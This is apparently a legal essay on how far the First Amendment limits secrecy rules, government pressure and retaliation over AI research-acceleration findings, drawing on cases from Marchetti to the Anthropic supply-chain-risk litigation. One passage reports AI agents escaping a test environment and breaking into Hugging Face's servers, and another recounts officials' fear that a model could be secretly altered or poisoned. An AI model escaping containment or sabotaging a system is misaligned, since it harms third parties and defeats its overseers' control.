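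Such a requirement would change the bargain that the courts approved in *Marchetti*. Marchetti could have refused to sign, and the CIA would then have withheld its secrets. A mathematician at Anthropic who must sign to continue her own research receives no secret in exchange for giving up the right to discuss what she already knows or is about to discover. *Snepp* allowed reasonable restrictions on the government's own employees, and she is not one. A court should therefore examine the requirement as a restriction on private speech, whatever she has signed. The NSA's best argument would be that a flaw in a cipher protecting military networks is as dangerous as any secret the government produced itself, but that would not justify controlling a chart of how much code AI writes.

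### Secrecy promises to a private employer

Trade secret law gives companies protection that the government lacks. An unpublished training method would easily qualify as a trade secret under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and an unpublished loss curve probably would too. The company can sue anyone who reveals the secret in breach of a duty, and a judge can award damages or issue an injunction.

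A laboratory can forbid its staff to discuss some subjects even though Congress could not. For example, Anthropic could make its coding figures confidential and fire an employee who disclosed them.

A judge can enforce such a promise despite being a government official. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Two Minnesota newspapers had promised to keep a political adviser's name secret in return for documents about a rival candidate, but then printed his name. He lost his job and sued. The Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that the First Amendment did not protect the papers from paying damages. It accepted that a court's enforcement of the promise was state action, but reasoned that the law on broken promises applied to everyone and that the newspapers had chosen the restriction themselves.

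People who never promised confidentiality are much safer. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop Robert Lane from posting confidential Ford documents on his website, although she thought he had probably violated the state's trade secret law. The California Supreme Court was less protective in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), which concerned the same DVD-copying program as *Corley*. The court held that a judge could forbid a man to post a trade secret that he knew someone else had obtained improperly. The justices stressed that the technical details contributed little to public debate. A laboratory would find it harder to make that argument about a measurement showing that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

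### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the researchers had disclosed.

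The researchers described the firings differently. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

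Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to speak to an outside evaluator and still send it something the company wanted to withhold. An outsider can't tell whether that happened here without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI's refusal to give specifics makes its account harder to assess, though it may have had privacy or security reasons for refusing.

On either account, the First Amendment doesn't help the researchers, because OpenAI is a private company. A public agency that fired them would have to justify the decision under a test that weighs an employee's speech against the employer's needs. The researchers could challenge OpenAI only under a contract or a statute, or by showing that the government was behind the firing, and neither account suggests that it was.

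The effect on public knowledge could still be considerable. According to the letter, the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had chilled open disagreement inside the company. If staff become afraid to speak to evaluators, outsiders will learn less about safety and research acceleration, even if no official censors anything.

### Secrecy clauses that the government requires

The First Amendment analysis changes if an agency is responsible for the secrecy clause. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a private decision becomes state action when the government coerces it, or encourages it so strongly that the choice is effectively the government's. Regulating a company is not enough, but a statute ordering every AI laboratory to prohibit its staff from discussing research acceleration would plainly qualify.

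Federal rules required private railways to test workers for drugs after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government action, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, forbidden railways to bargain away the power to test, and made plain that it wanted to share the results. An agency would be doing much the same if it invited laboratories to adopt a secrecy clause without requiring it, overrode state laws that protected employees, and asked for reports of violations.

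Employees may not know whether a confidentiality clause came from their employer or the government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) described the White House and AI companies developing secret safety measures together. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". An engineer fired for discussing such an examination would need the correspondence between the agency and her employer to prove that the government had required her silence.

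Proving state action would let the employee bring a First Amendment claim, but she would still have to win it. If the confidentiality clause protected only the agency's classified test questions, the government could rely on *Marchetti*. If it also covered the laboratory's own findings, the government would need a much stronger justification, even if it had the company write the contract.

### Whistleblower protection

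California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from using contracts or policies to prevent employees from making protected reports, and from retaliating against those who make them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves serious outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

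These protections have two large gaps for research acceleration information. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only tracks coding productivity would probably not qualify. They also protect reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people with the relevant authority inside the company, but not to the press or an outside evaluator. Korbak and his colleagues may well have had jobs that qualify, but SB 53 doesn't list METR among the permitted recipients. They would have to show that OpenAI retaliated for some other report, or that METR was acting for a permitted recipient.

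The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover a wider group, including contractors. It would protect reports about weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor. The bill would offer reinstatement and double back pay, and would stop employers from using contracts to remove these rights. It would not protect someone who simply posted a company's confidential figures online.

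Federal trade secret law already provides a narrower protection. A person isn't liable under trade secret statutes for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This wouldn't cover an employee who thinks the public should know how fast AI is improving but doesn't suspect that anyone has broken the law.

### The Espionage Act and private research

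The kind of prosecution Justice Byron White warned newspapers about in 1971 would most likely rely on the Espionage Act of 1917. One of its central provisions makes it a crime to willfully communicate information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it. If the information is not in a document or other object, the speaker must also have reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the speaker worked for an enemy, and the provision doesn't mention classification.

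In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defence" broadly, as "a generic concept of broad connotations" covering the armed forces and related preparations. Mihail Gorin, a Soviet citizen, had paid a civilian investigator in American naval intelligence for reports on Japanese activity in California. The Court thought the law clear enough because it required a guilty state of mind, and noted that someone passing on information the government had made public would rarely have one. Under that definition, a training method for a military drone relates to national defence. The link is much less obvious for a method that improves all language models, and weaker still for a chart of one company's results.

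Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Heine* (1945), which concerned a man who compiled public facts about American aircraft, gives private researchers more protection. Hand inferred that the armed services consented to the publication of information they had released themselves or had not tried to suppress. That helps METR when it analyses published figures. It helps a laboratory less if officials have asked it to keep a method secret, because prosecutors would argue that the government had withheld its consent. A request alone shouldn't turn a private discovery into a defence secret, but *Heine* doesn't settle the point.

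In *United States v. Morison* (1988), the Fourth Circuit held that the Act applies to leaks to the press. Samuel Morison, a civilian analyst in naval intelligence, had sent secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to *Jane's Defence Weekly* in 1984. The court upheld his conviction and rejected his argument that Congress had meant to punish only spies. It also approved jury instructions that required the photographs to be potentially damaging and closely held. But Morison had taken government photographs from a government office, in breach of a secrecy agreement, so his conviction offers little guidance on how courts would treat an engineer who discusses her employer's own experiments.

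*United States v. Rosen* (2006) is closer to the situation of people outside government. Prosecutors charged two lobbyists, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, with passing on defence information they had heard from officials. Judge T. S. Ellis held that the Espionage Act could apply to people who had never worked for the government. He required prosecutors to prove that the government had closely held the information and that the defendants knew disclosure could be harmful and unlawful. Because the information was oral, prosecutors also had to prove a bad-faith purpose. The government dropped the case in 2009.

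Under Ellis's approach, a private laboratory's findings would usually fall outside the Act, because the government can't closely hold information it doesn't have. Even if an agency has received a copy, it is hard to say who is "not entitled" to hear a fact that no classification rule covers. The courts in *Morison* and *Rosen* relied on the classification system to give "not entitled" a definite meaning. Mark and Scher propose that publishing classified AI research should carry consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. For research done entirely outside government, Congress would have to create a classification rule that covers it, and a court would still have to decide whether the punishment was constitutional.

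Cryptography is an exception, because a separate section of the Act punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully publishes classified information about American or foreign government codes. The section defines classified information as information an agency has specifically restricted for national security reasons, and it does not expressly require that the government own it. Prosecutors could therefore argue that the section covers an AI laboratory's discovery of a flaw in a government cipher. A court should hesitate to adopt that reading, because it would punish a private mathematician for publishing her own proof.

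The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, is a more natural fit for leaks of private AI research. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with companies in China. The Act's ordinary trade-secret offence requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, so it suits a case against someone who sells a method better than a case against someone who leaks a safety concern. It can't apply to OpenAI for publishing its own loss curve, because OpenAI owns that information.

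### Publishing what somebody else took

A journalist who receives a leak can often publish it even if the source broke the law. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. Someone left the tape in a local activist's mailbox, and the activist gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it. The union officials sued under wiretapping laws that banned disclosing such recordings as well as making them.

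The Supreme Court ruled for Vopper, 6 to 3. Justice Stevens wrote that the First Amendment protected the broadcasters despite someone else's crime, because they had no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a public issue. The government could punish the person who made the recording, and Stevens found little evidence that also punishing broadcasters would do much to prevent such crimes.

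The protection is narrower than the vote suggests, because Justices Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor joined the majority but emphasised the threat of violence and the speakers' limited claim to privacy. Stevens also expressly left open whether the law could punish the disclosure of trade secrets. A newspaper could defend printing a leaked chart of research acceleration by pointing to its importance for public policy, but would have more difficulty defending a complete training recipe, which would mostly benefit competitors.

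*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) treats an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI as a warning about employee access. The case also shows how a question about *Bartnicki* could arise. If somebody unlawfully recorded a research meeting and sent the file to a reporter, *Bartnicki* would help the reporter but not the person who made the recording. It also would not help a reporter who had planned the recording or planted the device. Asking an employee what happened at the meeting is ordinary journalism, and a court should not treat it as participation in a theft.

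The Supreme Court also did not decide in *Bartnicki* whether the Espionage Act can constitutionally apply to a publisher. In 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. His plea avoided a First Amendment ruling and so set no precedent, but the prosecution showed that the government was willing to use the Act against someone who had never worked for it.

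### Expert help for foreign groups

The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the 2010 case on expert help for terrorist groups, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to use international law peacefully and to petition the United Nations. The State Department had designated the party a foreign terrorist organisation. The plaintiffs argued that they supported only lawful activities.

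The justices ruled against the plaintiffs by 6 votes to 3. Chief Justice John Roberts, giving weight to the judgment of Congress and the executive, accepted that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence and make it appear more legitimate. But the law applied only to help given to a group or coordinated with it, so the plaintiffs could still write and say whatever they liked independently, including in the group's favour. Roberts added that the Court was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the government could show that such speech benefited terrorists.

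An AI researcher who privately coached a designated terrorist group in building a cyberweapon would be unlikely to succeed with a First Amendment defence. The researcher would have a stronger defence for publishing a method on an open website, even if the same group might read it. The distinction between private help and open publication also matters for Chinese laboratories, but competing with American laboratories does not make them terrorist organisations. Congress could try to forbid coordinated technical help to listed foreign military laboratories, with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* as its best precedent. It would still have to explain why Chief Justice Roberts's reasons in that case, which relied heavily on the special dangers of terrorism, applied to those laboratories.

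### One figure disclosed by four people

Suppose a laboratory has privately found that its AI agents halve the time needed to develop a new model. A current employee who posts the figure risks her job, and the company could sue her for breach of contract or for disclosing a trade secret. Prosecuting her would be much harder, because the figure belongs to the company and may never have reached the government.

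A company can't fire a former employee, but she normally still has a duty to protect its secrets, and any shares she owns may give it some leverage. In May 2024 OpenAI abandoned exit agreements under which departing staff could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. Even a valid agreement shouldn't stop her from using her general experience to argue that AI is accelerating research. If she once worked for the CIA, she owes the agency a separate duty, but only for material covered by its rules.

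The journalist who gets the figure from either of them would rely on *Bartnicki* to defend publishing it, but her source may be less well protected. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury about crimes they have witnessed or the sources who told them about crimes. A prosecutor who suspected theft of trade secrets could therefore try to make her name the employee, though Justice Department rules and some courts might protect her.

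An outside researcher who works out the same figure from public evidence is in the strongest legal position. Trade secret law expressly permits independent discovery, and *Heine* protects the analysis of public facts. But an employee at the laboratory may still break her contract by confirming the researcher's estimate.

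## Requests, pressure and retaliation

Officials who have no power to forbid a publication can still ask the author to withhold it. The First Amendment allows the request and lets the author agree, but it can limit officials who threaten the author or punish someone for refusing. Requests often leave little public record, so outsiders may not know whether an author withheld work willingly or out of fear.

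### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Until university researchers began publishing encryption methods in the late 1970s, the NSA had the field largely to itself. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted some control over this work but had no clear legal power to review it. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group of academics and officials.

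In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold a passage. An advisory committee would consider disagreements, but neither the author nor the journal would have to accept its advice.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, dissented, arguing that the NSA had not shown a need for restraints and that they would weaken civilian work on protecting data. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device, then lifted it after protests.

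Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the arrangement. The NSA rarely asked for changes, but in 1989 it objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and the company held the paper back. Someone with a review copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Gilmore had made no promise to the NSA and was not bound by any agreement it had with Xerox. The government did not prosecute him, and Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

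### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams found ways to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects.

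The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal body, recommended that the papers report their general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government passed this on to the authors and journals in December 2011 as a request. The equivalent in AI research is to publish a measurement of progress but withhold the method.

The journals delayed publication while officials looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. They never found a workable one, partly because details withheld from the public could fall under export controls. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods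 included.

The only compulsory restraint came from the Dutch government, which required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in April. The American request delayed the papers for several months without an order that anyone could challenge in court. That delay may have been reasonable, since it allowed a second look at a dangerous experiment. But the authors depended on federal grants, so they had more reason to cooperate than a privately funded laboratory would have.

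### The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

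No official request or order to withhold the methods is publicly known. The companies had a good reason of their own to stay silent, since an attacker could use a working method before banks and websites had replaced the vulnerable systems. On the public evidence, withholding the methods was a private decision and raises no First Amendment issue.

That could change if more facts emerge. The NSA was reportedly considering asking for a first look at such findings, and the Commerce Department had already forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. A court would want to know what officials said to the companies before December 5, and whether either company had planned to publish more. Telling the government first does not prove coercion or consent to censorship, because security researchers routinely warn those who can fix a flaw before describing it in public.

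### Conditions on research funding

An agency that pays for research can decide what to study, require the researchers to report their results to it, and ask to see a paper before publication, for example to protect patent rights. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government forbid family planning clinics to counsel patients about abortion within a programme it funded. But the Court has refused to let agencies use grants to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule requiring groups that received money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

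A trial judge applied this distinction to science in *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991). The National Institutes of Health had offered Stanford a contract to study an artificial heart device, on condition that officials could block the release of preliminary results. Stanford refused the condition and lost the contract. Judge Harold Greene held the condition unconstitutional because its standards were vague and it restricted the researchers' speech too broadly. He reasoned that *Rust* did not justify the condition because the clinics' staff could still speak freely outside the funded project, while Stanford's scientists could not discuss their findings anywhere. The ruling binds no other court, but it is the closest precedent for a university that wants to publish a federally funded measurement of research acceleration.

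Presidential policy also protects federally funded scientists. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1985, provides that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires secrecy, the agency should classify the work. It may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

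Officials in later administrations reaffirmed the directive, but it is an instruction to agencies and a president could withdraw it. It also excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it would not help a company with a Pentagon contract to design a product. But if a university team had a grant to measure how much AI agents speed up experiments, the agency would have to classify the work or find a statute that allowed the restriction before it could stop the team from reporting the result.

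### Persuasion and coercion

The leading case on informal censorship began with a Rhode Island commission that tried to protect young people from indecent books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies.

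Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice William Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats". The distributor was legally free to ignore the notices, but the Court looked at how the system worked in practice and found that it was a prior restraint with none of the usual safeguards.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to Maria Vullo, a financial regulator who supervised insurance companies in New York. After a school shooting in 2018, she allegedly told executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that the association could pursue its claim. Officials may criticise a speaker and urge others to shun it, but they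 may not use their power to punish or suppress its speech, directly or through a third party.

Lower courts often consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient saw the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court treated these factors as useful guides but none as decisive. The Court decided only whether the allegations, if true, described a violation. An appeals court later gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages if the law was not clearly established when they acted. A company may therefore have been coerced and still recover no damages from the official responsible.

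Suppose a Commerce Department official called OpenAI, explained why a new loss curve might help a foreign laboratory, and asked the company to wait a month. This would be persuasion, even if the official argued forcefully, but it would become coercion if the official added that the company's export licences might take longer to approve. A polite request is harder to classify when the official could obviously cause trouble for the company but does not mention it. The official's power alone does not make the request a threat, but recent history can. For example, Jeffrey Kessler's remark to Congress about his bureau's "tools" for limiting the spread of models would help a company argue that it had understood a later request as an order.

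### Proving who caused the silence

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how difficult it can be for anyone other than the company that received a government request to challenge it in court. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Some of the officials' messages were angry, and the platforms removed many posts. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case.

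In Murthy v. Missouri, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that each plaintiff had to connect a particular restriction to pressure from a particular official. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The plaintiffs also wanted an order covering future conduct, so they had to show that officials would probably cause them more harm. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought at least one plaintiff had shown enough to sue, and accused the majority of leaving a successful campaign of coercion unreviewed. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

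AI laboratories have even more reasons to withhold information than social media companies have to remove posts. They protect trade secrets and worry about competitors, and they may silence their own staff, as OpenAI's critics allege it did when it fired three safety researchers. If a laboratory cancelled a report after a call from a federal official, an outside group such as METR would have to show that the call, and not one of these other reasons, caused the cancellation. In Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court rejected social media users' claim that they could sue simply because they wanted to read other people's posts. It held that a reader needs a concrete connection to the particular speaker to sue.

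The laboratory itself would have a much easier case, because it would know why it cancelled the report and could produce the messages. But a company that gave in to avoid trouble with regulators is unlikely to sue them. Under *Murthy*, successful pressure may therefore never be challenged in court.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sued after it refused a government demand and the government punished it. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In July 2025, it also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

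That autumn the department began demanding a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained its position in private emails and discussed the risks in a long essay and a newspaper interview. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

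Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even non-military activity. He accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The department completed its formal paperwork the following week.

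More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It sued on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26.

### The three-part retaliation test

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts. A plaintiff who alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in the response. If the plaintiff shows all three, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

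The government argued that no protected speech was involved because the parties were negotiating a contract. Lin rejected this, partly because the Supreme Court had refused in *Vullo* to place pressure on "business practices and relationships" outside the First Amendment. Anthropic had spoken about how far the government should use AI for war and surveillance, a subject of great public concern. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage such speech.

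The main question was motive. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's posts and on the department's only analysis of the risk, a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought officials had punished the company to make a public example of it.

Lin also found that the government had failed to prove the contract dispute alone would have led to the same measures. The department had accepted similar restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. Its lawyers now wrote that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

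### Why the employee speech test did not apply

The government usually has more control over the speech of people who work for it than over the speech of the public. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. Under the test from that case, courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking about public matters against the employer's interest in running its services efficiently. The Supreme Court extended this approach to independent contractors in 1996.

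Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. It had barred Anthropic from work with every agency and tried to stop private companies from dealing with the company, using governmental powers that an ordinary customer does not have. She added that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*, since the sweeping measures bore little relation to the risk officials described.

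This distinction would matter to a laboratory that published an unwelcome measurement of research acceleration. If the Pentagon only declined to renew the laboratory's contract, *Pickering* would probably apply, and the government could argue that the publication had made the working relationship impossible. Its actions would be harder to defend if it also told banks and cloud providers to stop serving the laboratory.

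### How the court treated the national security claim

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she examined the government's evidence. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's technical staff explained that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each version before using it and had no specific reason to expect sabotage.

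The officials' own behaviour also weakened their claim that Anthropic was a threat. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company's services as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. On March 4, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing how the government might use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

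*Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) treats the decision as a lesson about flimsy security allegations and hostile social media posts. More careful officials could also learn from it. If the government had written a calm memorandum with real technical evidence and excluded Claude only from sensitive systems, Lin would have had much less reason to infer retaliation.

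Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the procurement law he used. She set aside the designation and approved a permanent injunction, but left the department free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth had also excluded Claude under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court said Anthropic had not shown that its speech "has been chilled during the pendency of this litigation". On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion 2 to 1.

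Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but he found no causal connection between the two. His opinion, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the order of events. The department had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January, and acted only when the company finally refused the contract term. Katsas thought that officials' angry rhetoric was seldom a sound basis for judging whether their actions were lawful.

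Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused the contract term and publicly criticised the demand, so the punishment a day later could have been a response to either. Katsas's explanation, a contract dispute, better fits the threat, because Hegseth made it two days before the statement and tied it to the contract term. Lin's explanation, retaliation for the criticism, better accounts for the breadth of the measures. A dispute over military uses of Claude does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it, or why a contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. The Washington court was reviewing a narrower exclusion, which a contract dispute could more easily justify.

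The two procurement laws also differ. The law Lin considered concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product's operation, even with good intentions, and said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law required deception or subversion, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She did not reach the First Amendment question.

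On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

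If Katsas's opinion survives, officials may try to present disputes about speech as disputes about contracts. An agency could ask every AI supplier to promise not to publish measurements of AI progress, then exclude a company that refused and cite the missing promise as the reason. The opinion does not extend to that case, because the term Anthropic rejected concerned how the military could use a product. A term restricting what a supplier could publish about its own private research would itself burden speech, and the supplier would have a good argument against it under the Supreme Court's 2013 decision on AIDS funding.

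### Visas for technology researchers

The government can also put pressure on individual researchers who are not American citizens. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research is challenging an immigration policy that allows officials to deny or revoke visas and detain or deport people. The coalition says the policy targets foreign researchers, fact-checkers and online safety workers because of their work. The government describes it as a response to the "censorship" of Americans online. The coalition's lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, say that some researchers have cut back their work or withdrawn from public debate.

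A federal court in Washington suspended the policy on July 14, 2026 while the case continues, and clarified on November 4 that the suspension covers a disputed paragraph, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The case concerns people who study or moderate online platforms, so it does not directly protect a foreign engineer who measures research acceleration at an AI laboratory. But such an engineer could be especially vulnerable to an official's quiet request, because anyone who loses a visa could also lose their job and the right to stay in the country.

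## Restrictions on research acceleration information put to the test

If a laboratory ignores an official's request to stay silent, the government has to defend an open restriction in court. Its best case would rest on five premises: publication would help a rival or a dangerous actor, the harm would be grave, it would follow directly and soon, it would be irreversible, and an order would prevent it. These premises combine the 1971 Pentagon Papers test with the concerns in *Nebraska Press*, and an injunction would be hard to justify if any one failed. The evidence from 2026 supports restricting the publication of methods much more strongly than restricting the publication of measurements.

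### Help for a rival

The government's best evidence comes from Anthropic. In autumn 2026 the company gave METR confidential data so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

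But Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, let METR publish its main conclusions while withholding the details behind them. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI had probably caused most of the change.

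The redactions probably included some measurements too. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quoted, strongly suspected that the full assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic published figures of that kind a month after redacting them. A redaction is also weak evidence that disclosure would harm the country, because a company wants to keep its lead over both American and Chinese competitors and loses little by redacting too much. A court would want an engineer to explain what a foreign laboratory could do with each item.

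A loss curve is of limited use to a rival laboratory. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't run the same test and compare scores. Raschka wished OpenAI had plotted the losses against the computing power used in training. That plot would help a rival more because it would show how much of the gain came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

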